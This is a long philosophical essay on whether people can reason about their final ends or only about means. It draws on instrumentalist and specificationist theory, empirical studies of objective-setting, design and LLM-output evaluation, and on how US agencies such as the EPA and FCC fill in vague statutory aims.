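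Fehige thinks this kind of discovery can be hard work, and that people can do it well or badly. Picturing a possible end carefully, for example, is usually a better method than consulting a psychic. Millgram claims that people have to learn from experience how much new things matter, and Fehige replies in a similar way. He asks why it would not be enough for people to consider how they would have felt if they had vividly imagined the new things beforehand, however difficult that might be.

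His main argument is that every desire has a content. If a man would stop wanting something as soon as he properly understood what it was, it is hard to see how he ever wanted that thing. This is persuasive for someone who dreams of living in a lighthouse until he imagines what winter there would be like.

It is less persuasive about vague ends. A person can fully grasp the idea of a comfortable house without learning where the kitchen should go. To picture such a house in full, she has to put the kitchen somewhere, and she has then filled in the detail she was supposed to discover. A defender of Fehige could answer that "comfort" is only her shorthand for many definite dispositions, one towards each house she might picture. She had these dispositions before she pictured any house, so her belief about what she wants is true if it matches them.

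This answer matters because a belief about one's own end needs some fact to make it true or false, and there may not always be one. How much a house pleases the couple may depend on which house they pictured just before it. The test already excludes drunkenness, bad moods and distraction, and Fehige says he can exclude any other troublesome case as it comes up. But the order in which the architect unrolls her drawings is not obviously a distortion, since she has to start with one. To exclude the wrong order, we would have to know which order was right. If no order is right, "we always wanted a separate kitchen" may have become true only when the couple saw the sketches.

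Fehige anticipates the related complaint that he has hidden reasoning about ends inside his definition of a desire. He replies that full picturing detects desires rather than shaping them. This reply fails for the couple if they had no definite preference to detect.

### Trade-offs at the ditch

A further redescription, aimed at Dewey, is that the person has several ends with fixed weights, and that what looks like a revised end is a trade-off among them. It fits the walker at the ditch very well. Suppose reaching the lake is worth 10 to her, a fall would cost her 50, and the chance of falling off this log is 0.3. Crossing is then worth

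10 − (0.3 × 50) = 10 − 15 = −5,

and staying where she is is worth 0, so she stays. With a sturdier log and a 0.1 chance of falling, crossing would be worth 10 − 5 = 5, and she would go. Her plan depends on the log, but the 10 and the 50 are the same in both cases, so none of her preferences has changed. (The sum assumes that she gets to the lake even if she falls. If a fall would end the walk, crossing by the first log is worth (0.7 × 10) − 15 = −8.)

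An instrumentalist can count the bear as one more disadvantage in the same calculation, and so can accept Dewey's advice to look at means and consequences together.

In *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Millgram argues that learning what one's desires are really for can show that they are incompatible, so that reason requires a revision. The same reasoning provides a reply, since the walker can go on wanting both the lake and her safety and act on the stronger desire today.

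The critics will ask where the 10 and the 50 came from, since nobody arrives at a ditch with such figures in mind. Decision theorists reply that she doesn't need to have them in mind. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. An observer could work out the numbers from her choices. If she would cross at any risk below 0.2 and refuse at any risk above it, a fall is five times as bad for her as the lake is good.

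One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The critics can doubt that she meets it. Suppose she is sure that she would cross at a risk of 0.05 and refuse at 0.4, but has no settled view about the risks in between. If the lake is worth 10, the value of a fall could then be anything from −25 to −200. At a risk of 0.3, crossing is worth 2.5 if a fall is worth −25, and −50 if a fall is worth −200. She can't use the calculation to choose until she has decided how much she minds the risk, which is what she was deliberating about.

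Afterwards a theorist can write down numbers that fit her decision, but they are not evidence that she had those preferences beforehand. Nor is it agreed that a rational person must have complete preferences. Michael Mandler's chapter in *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (Millgram, 2001) has the subtitle "Rationality Implies Completeness or Transitivity but Not Both". (Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.)

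This objection matters less for the walker than for the Raiffas. Most people would refuse a 30% chance of a bad injury on a walk to a lake, and they don't need exact weights to decide that. The Raiffas' answer, however, changed with the weight they gave to culture.

### Choosing an end in order to have one

Some philosophers take positions between the two camps. Schmidtz uses only means–end reasoning, but argues that it can justify choosing a final end. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life and badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and then pursues surgery for its own sake.

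Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. She chose surgery because it would give her a career, but she can pursue it for different reasons. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about it. But settling on a career stops being a goal once she has settled on surgery, and this does not make surgery pointless.

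This is a good answer to the last step of the regress argument, that nothing can justify a final end. Choosing the end can serve a purpose even if the end itself serves none. Schmidtz says it is a question of psychology whether people come to love for its own sake what they first chose for another reason. It seems plain that some do.

Schmidtz has less to say about why Kate should choose surgery over law, since either would have given her a career. The couple's problem also differs from Kate's, because she achieves her maieutic end by settling on a career, while the couple could settle firmly on a house and find it uncomfortable. He distinguishes maieutic ends from "schematic" ones, such as getting some exercise, which nobody can act on before choosing a particular form of exercise. The couple's end, comfort, is schematic in this sense.

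### Plans with gaps and actions with parts

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), describes reasoning that looks very much like specification. People commit themselves to plans before working out the details, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others. In his example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. His plan to meet a friend in the afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost in choosing between a cab and a bus. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality requires people to fill in partial plans over time.

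Still, the gaps in this plan concern means and preliminary steps, and Bratman knows what would count as being in San Francisco. He also assumes that practical rationality ultimately consists in satisfying rational desires. An instrumentalist can therefore accept his account of planning in stages. That account even gives her a reason to leave an end vague for a while, since the couple gain nothing by deciding where the piano will go before they have bought the plot.

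Bratman also gives a reason for caution about Dewey's advice to keep ends open to revision. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. Reconsidering would take time and could upset his other plans. So it can be reasonable for him to go to the play, even if he would reasonably have chosen a concert had he reconsidered.

Candace Vogler looks to the structure of actions for what is true in instrumentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains her view with a persimmon and hazelnut salad. The cook chops the nuts, slices the fruit, adds watercress and tosses it all with the dressing. Chopping nuts is rational as a step towards the finished salad, but it would be irrational to keep chopping once the salad was finished. Vogler claims that whenever, or almost whenever, people have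 a reason to act, they have a "calculative" reason, namely that the act is a step towards or a part of something larger that they are doing. Any other reasons they have presuppose a calculative one.

If Vogler is right, specification does not compete with part–whole reasoning. Building a separate kitchen is part of building the couple's house, however they came to want one. But the cook has a recipe and knows what a finished salad is, while the couple did not know what their finished house would be like and so could not yet say which steps led to it. Vogler's account covers the reasons they have once they know what the house will be like, but it does not explain how they decide. She would not count this as a fault, because she does not think questions about rationality are about the thoughts that lead up to a decision.

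### Was there a preference to find?

Part of the objection to instrumentalism concerns whether ends are worth pursuing, not whether they are vague. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, reports the argument that people have reason to take the means to their ends only if the ends are worth pursuing. Esterhazy (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that a desire can't make conduct rational if it involves no judgement that its object is good. Fehige disagrees. He thinks it is rational for someone to count blades of grass if she has really set her heart on it and none of her other desires is at stake. Counting blades of grass is already a definite end, so specifying it further would not help either side.

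Where ends are vague, the main question left is whether people have a determinate preference before they deliberate. Suppose an architect showed many couples drawings of various houses and asked them to imagine each house in detail and rate it. If the ratings predicted what each couple chose months later, whatever order they saw the drawings in, we would naturally say that the drawings had helped them discover what they wanted. It would support the critics if similar couples preferred different kitchens because they had seen different drawings first, and kept those preferences after studying all the drawings. An instrumentalist could still say that some couples had imagined the houses badly, but she would have to identify them without relying on their final choices.

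Another test is to offer a small bonus. If a couple can't choose between an open kitchen and a separate one because they are indifferent, making the open kitchen £100 cheaper should decide the matter. If they still can't choose, they were probably not indifferent. But we still wouldn't know whether they had a preference they had yet to discover or had no preference.

An instrumentalist can always say that whatever the couple finally chose is what they had wanted from the start. No choice could then count against her view, but saying that they "discovered" their preference would tell us only that they made a choice. Which account is right matters in practice to the architect. If the couple already have a preference, she can be wrong about it before she draws anything, but if they don't, whichever drawing she shows them first may help determine what they want.

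## Do people discover what they want by pursuing it?

Suppose one of the couple looks at the architect's sketches and asks for a separate kitchen. She may have wanted one for years and forgotten to mention it. She may have noticed on the plan that cooking smells would reach the bedrooms, which she would always have hated. Or she may have begun to care about something that did not matter to her before. Her request would be the same in all three cases. An instrumentalist can easily explain the first two, so Dewey and the specificationists need evidence that people also form new ends, or more definite ones, while they work on the means.

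### What people leave off their lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a list of 28, such as location and the choice of electives, and marked any that matched something they had already written. Among the 62 students who filled in the forms correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them, and 71% had missed at least one of the five they ranked highest. In a second study of 70 students, who ranked their objectives a week later, 35% had missed the one they put first.

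In the third study, 28 students were still deciding which summer internship to take. They had a week to think and got a reminder halfway through, but missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had thought of 7.4. The researchers also added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. The students rated it 2.9, so they were not just approving whatever they saw.

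Forgetting explains these results better than the idea that people don't know what they want until they pursue it. The students in the first two studies had already chosen a school, so if pursuing a goal revealed what it involved, they should have been able to write long lists, and they couldn't. The studies also count means together with ends. A student who ticks "good networking contacts" may want them only to get a job, so we can't tell how many final ends the students left out.

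In a follow-up, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, compared 154 students who were still choosing an internship with 141 who had recently chosen one. The first group listed 6.55 objectives on average and the second 6.22, which is no reliable difference. (The two groups could still have listed different objectives.)

All 295 students could then add to their lists. Those told only to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Others read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first and can find more with further thought, and they added 2.77. Neither group had seen new internships or suggestions in between, so new facts about the options can't explain the additions. Overall, students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones. Some of the added objectives were probably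 in memory all along, but Bond and colleagues allow that people may also construct objectives on the spot from more general knowledge. We can't tell from the experiment which objectives students recalled and which they constructed.

The earlier paper also describes interviews with 12 executives about what a new software company should aim for. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and each executive had mentioned about 14 of them. The group then agreed that the whole list described what the company wanted. An executive who accepts a colleague's objective may be remembering something he forgot to say, or he may be agreeing to something new.

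### Designers who change the brief

People who work on a task for several hours have time to remember things, but they also come across new facts and options. *Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) describes a study in which nine experienced industrial designers each had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud on camera and could ask for information sheets about the passengers, the client or the materials.

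After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then realised that the train's toilets were already a kind of disposal system, and asked how they worked. When he learned that they emptied straight on to the rails, he was shocked and decided to change that too. He began to design a container that would suck in all the litter and compress it, and asked to discuss his reading of the brief with the railway company.

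This is much closer to what Dewey described than anything in the studies of lists, because the designer found his new goal while considering a means to the old one. But he had also learned a fact about the toilets, and if he already disliked crude engineering, that fact is enough to explain why he wanted to change them. Dorst and Cross did not ask him beforehand what he would think of such toilets, so we can't tell whether his standards changed.

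Another designer expanded his task from designing a bin to designing a whole system, including how to carry the litter off the train. He later dropped the new emptying method, and then gave up the idea of building the bin into a seat because he was short of time. He was fitting the task to the time he had, which people can do without changing their minds about what is worth doing.

All nine designers also decided to collect newspapers separately, and each thought the idea was original. So did all 21 students who had done the same exercise in an earlier study. According to the information sheets, newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, and cleaners complained about collecting them. Since all thirty people redefined the problem in the same way after reading the same facts, the facts probably account for most of the change.

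The designers were also working for a client, and few people, if any, want a litter bin for its own sake. Dorst and Cross had no comparison group with a fixed brief. Design researchers call the joint development of problem and solution "co-evolution", and *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that it happened regularly in a design team too, often at the leader's prompting. However, a review of this research, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, found that people use the term for a range of distinct concepts. We therefore can't learn how often anyone's ends changed by counting episodes of co-evolution.

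### Changing the criteria while grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed a similar process in people judging the work of a language model, an AI system that produces text. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The nine participants, who built software with such models, had up to 40 minutes to grade its answers as good or bad and settle on criteria for automatic checks.

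Participants needed criteria to grade answers, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. The researchers call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. They had relaxed their standard, perhaps because they had learned what the model could do. This change was not a specification in Richardson's sense, because an answer can meet the new criterion and fail the old one.

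A rule about hashtags is a better example of specification. The model was not supposed to pick out hashtags, but the rule left open whether an answer could list "Nike" if the tweet contained "#Nike". One participant thought it couldn't and another thought it could. A third began to rethink the rule after seeing that some answers kept the symbol and others dropped it, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Each of them had to decide what would count as following the rule. But nobody had asked them about this case before they started grading. They might have given the same answers then, in which case the grading only raised the question.

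This was a small study of a task that the researchers supplied, and the participants did not have to live with the results. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. No second group graded different answers, so we don't know how much the criteria depended on the answers people saw.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises that question after finding similar changes among both subject experts and ordinary users. Some themes also became less common in people's criteria once they reviewed actual outputs, possibly because the outputs narrowed their attention. Similarly, in another of Bond and colleagues' experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their lists missed 10.8 of the objectives they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. So examples can make people overlook things they care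 about, and someone who drops a criterion during grading may only have forgotten it.

Criteria do not always change much. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people scoring essays with an AI system checked the criteria it had derived for them and seldom deleted any. They may have recognised the criteria as their own, or accepted the system's list because it seemed reasonable.

### Undecided users, real and simulated

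*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests how language models handle changing goals. The researchers took tasks that normally come with full instructions and spread the instructions over a conversation, revising or redirecting some of them. The models did substantially worse than when they had all the instructions at the start. Because the changes were scripted, the study can't show how often real users change their goals.

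*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about people who don't yet know what they want. In its hypothetical example, someone asks an AI system for a personal essay and finds the tone wrong, but can't say what tone would be right. She rejects an emotional draft, then a distant one, and eventually realises that she wants an essay that is revealing but restrained.

To train a model to help such people, the researchers gave each simulated user a tree of wishes. A simulated user might start by wanting a poem with an animal in it. If the model offers a poem about a dog, the user may discover that she wants a pet, and only then can she discover that the pet should be a cat. But the researchers build each tree from a finished text or picture before the conversation starts, so the simulated user has a settled preference to find, as Fehige thinks people generally do. Kim and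 colleagues acknowledge that real users may instead form their intents entirely during the interaction, which would give the AI system more influence over what they end up wanting. Their simulated users also never abandon a wish once they discover it.

When 75 people did writing tasks with different models, those using the specially trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner. The model may have helped them find what they already wanted, or it may have led them to something they were happy to accept. Measuring satisfaction and speed can't distinguish between these explanations.

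### Evidence for settled goals

Research by Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and other psychologists seems to favour deciding on ends first. According to Bond and colleagues, this research shows that people tend to do better at many tasks when they have a specific goal that is difficult but attainable. For example, in their own experiment with the 295 students, those told to add at least three objectives added 3.08 on average, those told to add six added 3.90, and those told to add nine added 4.87.

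But writing down nine objectives is a definite target. The couple could give their architect an equally definite one, such as a bedroom that stays at 20 degrees in January, and this might well improve her work. They would still have to find out whether 20 degrees was comfortable. A specificationist can welcome the research on goal setting, since it gives people a reason to make vague ends definite.

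Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, provide better evidence that priorities can be stable. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh came from a human and was the same both times, though the researchers did not know it would be. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. A single person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

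Yet the weight they gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities when judging an idea stayed much the same. An instrumentalist would expect this if people have fixed priorities and apply them unevenly. It also means that one person's change of mind is weak evidence that they have adopted a new end.

However, the finding is about the group. The analysis estimated one set of weights for all 63 researchers, so if some came to care more about originality and others less, the changes could have cancelled out. The researchers also judge research ideas for a living, so their priorities may have settled years ago, while the couple have never commissioned a house.

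Zhang and colleagues also asked the researchers directly how important each quality was to them. Scores that combined these stated weights with the researchers' ratings of the idea on each quality predicted their overall ratings well. This may be only weak evidence that people's stated priorities match the ones they use, because many other sensible weights might have predicted the overall ratings nearly as well.

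### How to tell a new end from a forgotten one

A study that separated forgetting, learning a fact and forming a new end would have to deal with them one at a time. With students choosing internships, it could go like this:

1. The students list their objectives, try hard to add more, then go through a long master list and rate everything on it. If one of these objectives comes up again later, they already had it.
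2. All the students read the same detailed descriptions of the jobs and rate their objectives again. Changes at this point probably come from the facts.
3. Each student works for a month at a bank and a month at a charity, and the researchers draw lots to decide who starts where. Another group waits and does neither.
4. Months later, everyone rates the objectives again.

The waiting group would show how much ratings change on their own. As with couples who see different drawings first, a lasting difference between students who started at the bank and students who started at the charity would count against the view that they had all simply discovered what they already wanted.

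Dewey could still be right if the order of the two jobs made no difference, since doing both might give everyone the same new end. Comparing the students with the waiting group would show that the students' priorities had changed, but not whether they had formed a new end or learned something about work that can't be conveyed in a written description.

Parts of this design already exist. Bond and colleagues showed how much people can add to their lists without seeing any new options, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much people's ratings of the same thing vary. Neither team randomly assigned people to pursue one option before another and then checked months later what they cared about.

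## Can officials carry out a policy without deciding what it aims at?

A student can change her mind about what she wants from an internship without anyone's permission, but an official who changes a public policy's aim takes over a decision that, on the usual view of democracy, belongs to elected politicians. Governments were trying to separate setting a policy's aims from carrying it out long before anyone could hand a goal to an AI system. If officials cannot carry out a policy without deciding part of its aim, voters control less than the usual view suggests.

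### Politics and administration

In the nineteenth century, American parties that won elections gave government jobs to their supporters, whether or not they could do the work. Woodrow Wilson, a young political scientist who later became president, wanted a professional civil service instead. In "The Study of Administration" (1887), he argued that "politics sets the tasks for administration" but should not meddle in how officials carry them out. He thought Americans could learn efficient administration from European monarchies without adopting their political aims, just as someone who sees a murderer sharpening a knife can copy his technique without sharing his plans for the knife.

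Frank Goodnow gave the doctrine its standard form in *Politics and Administration* (1900). Politics, he wrote, is the expression of the will of the state, and administration is the execution of that will. Later writers often credit Wilson and Goodnow with a sharper division than either believed in. Wilson thought an administrator should have a will of his own in choosing means. Goodnow admitted that legislatures usually leave the executing authorities to express the details of the state's will.

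Goodnow concedes more than he seems to. If a legislature asks for "decent housing", a housing officer has to decide whether a flat without a bathroom is decent, and in doing so decides part of the policy's aim. The murderer's methods are easier to borrow because a sharp knife is much the same whoever wants it.

The American political scientist Herbert Simon reworked the doctrine in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) by placing the division within each decision instead of between two groups of people. In his account, every decision rests on factual premises, which are true or false, and value premises, which are neither. When a city plans a new fire station, for example, how much sooner the engines would arrive is a factual question, while how much a burnt warehouse matters compared with an injured tenant is a question of value. Like Hume, Simon thought no expertise could show that a value was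 correct, so he wanted elected bodies to have the last word on values and experts to have more independence on facts.

For this to work, politicians have to state their objectives precisely enough that someone can measure how far a policy has achieved them. "Reduce fire losses" comes close, provided the council also says how to count a loss, but "make the city safe" is too vague. Simon also conceded that people can rarely separate means from ends completely, because they care about the means too. A council could reduce fires by sending inspectors into everyone's kitchen, but many residents would object however few fires there were.

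### Choosing values and policies together

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, doubted that officials could rank their values before choosing a policy. He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, he lists every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. He then considers every possible policy, from abolishing the market to abolishing all controls, and picks the one that achieves the most value overall. Lindblom thought this would take an impossible amount of knowledge. A real administrator would aim mainly to keep prices level, consider a few other goals and ignore the rest.

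Lindblom called the textbook method "root" and the realistic one "branch". In the branch method, as the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarises it, choosing values and analysing policies are "closely intertwined". For example, an administrator might compare a policy that would leave inflation at 2% and unemployment at 5% with one that would leave inflation at 3% and unemployment at 4.5%. He only has to decide whether half a point less unemployment is worth an extra point of inflation in this situation. He need not say how much employment matters in general, and he might answer differently if unemployment were 12%. When he chooses a policy, he also decides, for the time being, how much each value counts.

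An instrumentalist can say that the administrator has merely discovered a trade-off he always preferred. But the preference is still his own, and nobody elected him. This is a problem for Wilson and Goodnow whichever theory of practical reason is right.

Lindblom also thought people could agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In his example, American liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen the government's welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. He concluded that agreement on a policy is often the only practical test of whether it is a good one. *What Is a Rational Choice?* reports that his followers later attacked a federal budgeting system for seeking explicit agreement on final objectives, which they thought caused needless conflict. It replies that some reference to ends is still necessary.

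Agreement of this kind gives an official little guidance in a case nobody discussed. Suppose an employer with a generous pension scheme asks to be exempt from the insurance. An official who thinks the law exists to take pressure off employers will be inclined to grant the exemption, while one who thinks it exists to give everyone the same public pension will refuse. Congress left the purpose open, so the official has to decide which purpose to follow.

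### Who fills in the law?

In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson applied his idea of specification to government agencies. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Legislators give agencies vague aims, because they can't foresee every case or can't agree on anything more definite.
2. An agency has to specify such an aim before it can act on it.
3. Several specifications usually fit the law, and some people do better under one than under another.
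4. Officials who choose between them therefore exercise power over citizens, and it is misleading to call their choice technical.
5. If citizens have no part in the choice, the officials dominate them, even if they choose well.

The law on American disability benefits, for example, defines a disabled worker roughly as someone whose condition prevents any "substantial gainful activity". Unelected officials decide how much a person can earn before her work counts as substantial. A woman who earns slightly more than their figure may lose her benefit.

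The last step is the most doubtful. Richardson defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives, and officials who must answer to Congress and the courts cannot act however they like. Some critics of agencies therefore want to give Congress or the president more control over them. Havasy (2024), in *Radical Administrative Law*, accepts that agencies' power over citizens is a real problem but thinks these critics turn to this remedy too quickly. It would give the disabled woman only indirect control, through politicians who may never look at the earnings limit.

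Richardson wants citizens to take part more directly. In *Selected works in Political Philosophy*, he describes the aim as reaching reasonable compromises through fair deliberation directed at the truth. He thinks this deliberation should continue inside agencies after legislators have passed a law. American agencies already have to publish most proposed rules and consider the public's comments. Richardson also sees promise in negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency brings together representatives of the affected groups to work out a rule before publishing a proposal. He rejects cost–benefit analysis as a way of settling public aims because analysts who use it take people's preferences as they stand and leave people no room to revise their ends together.

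Koullas (2009), in *Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?*, argues that an agency with these reforms would no longer be a bureaucracy as the German sociologist Max Weber understood the term. Stilz (2023), discussing another theorist in *Kantian democracy and public administration*, makes the related point that anyone who worries enough about officials deciding alone may have to abolish the bureaucratic state. Richardson need not object to giving up the word "bureaucracy". But Weber's officials protect people against favouritism by applying general rules to everyone, and negotiation among interested groups could weaken that protection.

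### Why not draw lots?

Estlund (2005), in *What's So Rickety?*, objects to how Richardson justifies public deliberation. Richardson thinks political questions have better and worse answers and that citizens should try to find the better ones. But he does not claim that they tend to succeed, and calls that claim a "rickety" support for democracy. Richardson thinks a decision is legitimate because it comes from a fair process in which people have roughly equal power.

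Estlund replies that if only fairness matters, and not the quality of the decision, a government might as well choose policies at random. A lottery is perfectly fair and requires no deliberation. Appealing to people's right to make their own mistakes does not help either, because when a majority cuts taxes so deeply that urban schools fail, the pupils suffer for other people's mistake. Estlund thinks Richardson should accept that deliberation tends to produce better decisions under good conditions. Existing democracies may fall short of those conditions, but Estlund does not count that as an objection to the standard.

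The lottery objection is hard to answer when the right decision does not depend on what citizens think, as when officials must decide whether a chemical damages lungs. It is weaker when officials are specifying a vague public aim, because what counts as achieving it may partly depend on what the public can accept, just as what counts as comfortable depends on the couple. Officials might learn something about which risks people are willing to live with by asking them, but not by drawing lots. But Richardson would then be defending deliberation because it leads to better-informed decisions, which is close to the position he wanted to avoid.

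### A number for ozone

In 1970 Congress instructed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency replaced its ozone limit, which used one-hour averages, with a limit of 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours. According to the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), an eight-hour limit of 0.09 would have roughly continued the old level of protection, so the new limit was stricter.

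Even the 0.08 limit was not definite enough to apply, because Congress had not said how to judge whether a site met it. Under the 1997 regulation, officials took the fourth-highest daily eight-hour reading at a monitoring site each year, and the site met the standard if these readings averaged no more than 0.08 over three years. A site could therefore have three much worse days every summer and still comply.

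The EPA couldn't get its number from medical research alone, either. The challengers argued that ozone does some harm at any concentration above zero, and the Court was willing to decide the case on that basis. Suppose each additional hundredth of a part per million puts another 1,000 people in hospital every year. Lowering the limit from 0.09 to 0.08 would prevent 1,000 admissions a year, and lowering it to 0.07 would prevent another 1,000, so these figures give no reason to stop at 0.08. The EPA argued that the effects at lower levels were less certain and less serious, and that 0.07 was closer to levels that ozone sometimes reaches naturally. These reasons are sensible, but another administrator could have weighed them differently and chosen a different number.

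A trucking association, other businesses and three states challenged the standard in court. The US Constitution gives all legislative powers to Congress, and since 1928 the Supreme Court has held that Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A federal appeals court found no such principle in the EPA's reading of the law, because the agency had not explained how much ozone was too much. The court sent the standard back so that the EPA could adopt a narrower reading.

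The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by limiting its own power, since choosing the limits would itself exercise the power that Congress may not give away. But he thought this delegation was lawful, because "requisite" meant sufficient but not more than necessary, and the Court had never required Congress to say exactly how much of a harm was too much. For example, it had let officials recover "excess profits" from wartime contractors although Congress had not said how much profit was excessive. The Court had found the principle missing from only two statutes, both times in 1935. One gave no guidance at all, and the other let officials regulate the entire economy in the name of "fair competition".

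Congress must therefore give an agency some end, with more guidance when more is at stake, but can leave much of the specification to the agency. Scalia said the EPA was not exercising legislative power in setting the ozone limit. Justice John Paul Stevens also thought the delegation was lawful, but he considered Scalia's description a pretence. Everyone would have called the limit legislation if Congress had chosen it, and Stevens saw no reason to use a different word when an agency chose it. His description fits the limit better, since the EPA had decided part of what the law required of people.

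### Leaving out the cost

The businesses also wanted the EPA to consider the cost of its standards. They argued that a very strict standard could close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty might damage people's health more than the ozone had. All nine justices agreed that the law did not allow the EPA to consider cost. Scalia accepted that such harm was possible but replied that Congress had provided for it elsewhere in the law. States, for instance, consider cost when they decide which sources have to cut their emissions.

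The EPA may therefore specify its end but may not revise it in the light of the means. Congress is the body that can appraise ends and means together, as Dewey advised. It had commissioned studies of the cost of clean air before it passed the 1970 law, and it can change the law if the cost turns out to be too high. The ruling thus supports a division of authority without implying that anyone can deliberate well about ends while ignoring means.

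Justice Stephen Breyer explained why Congress might want such a division. He thought regulators should normally consider all of a rule's bad effects. But in 1970 Congress meant to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of technology that does not exist yet. When Congress required a 90% cut in certain car emissions, opponents warned that this could destroy the car industry. Manufacturers developed the catalytic converter, emissions fell substantially, and the industry survived. Dewey's advice to examine the means is hard to follow when the means have not been invented, and people may invent them only because someone refuses to relax the end.

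It is less clear that an official can leave cost out of her thinking altogether. Breyer said that the EPA need not eliminate every risk and may consider how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates. He pointed out that people call football equipment safe but would call equally risky drinking water unsafe. But people tolerate football's risks because they enjoy the game and could avoid the risks only by giving it up. An administrator who asks how much risk from ozone people will tolerate is therefore asking partly about cost, even if she never sees a dollar estimate. The businesses suspected that the EPA was already secretly considering costs. Scalia answered that proof of this would be grounds for throwing out the standards. Such proof would be hard to find, since an administrator could arrive at 0.08 whether or not she had considered costs.

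The appeals court upheld the ozone limit in 2002. The EPA has to review its standards every five years, and it lowered the limit to 0.075 parts per million in 2008 and 0.070 in 2015. The agency can revise its specification because of new evidence about health, but not because of new evidence about cost.

### An aim that Congress expects to change

In 2025 the Supreme Court considered a delegation that is open-ended in a different way. In 1996 Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to promote "universal service", roughly affordable communications throughout the country. Telecommunications companies pay for this through a fund, which a private company helps the FCC run. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Court held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance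 and that the private company only gave advice, which the FCC was free to reject.

The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on how much money the FCC could raise. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation’s Reckoning for Another Day*, which criticizes the decision, reports that Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected this demand. Kagan read the law's call for "sufficient" support as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, much as Scalia had read "requisite".

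Congress had also defined universal service as an "evolving level" of service and told the FCC to update it as technology changed. The FCC must consider which services are essential to education, health or safety, and which ones most households have already chosen to buy. Congress thus directed the FCC to keep respecifying the end. This is closer to what Dewey wanted than the ozone law is, because what people buy and what companies can provide may change the aim.

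The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the intelligible-principle test "remarkably lax". Judges took back some control in *Loper Bright* (2024), when the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. But if they conclude that Congress left a choice to the agency, as it did with the level of ozone, they check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

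### Standards that outsiders can't apply

To help specify an aim or review the result, citizens and judges respectively must be able to follow what the agency did. Millgram doubts that outsiders generally can. Specialists learn a vocabulary that other people do not understand, and they absorb standards stated in it. Even what counts as a good argument varies from field to field. Specialists' preferences come to depend on these standards too, so an outsider may be unable to understand what a specialist wants, let alone judge whether she should want it.

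Non-scientists have this problem too. In *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, Lumsden and Ulatowski repeat Millgram's story of standing on his own roof, unable to understand his roofer. They add that someone who wants to know whether Auckland's Sky Tower would survive a large earthquake may not know whether to ask a geophysicist, a structural engineer or a geologist, and may be unable to tell an expert from a fraud.

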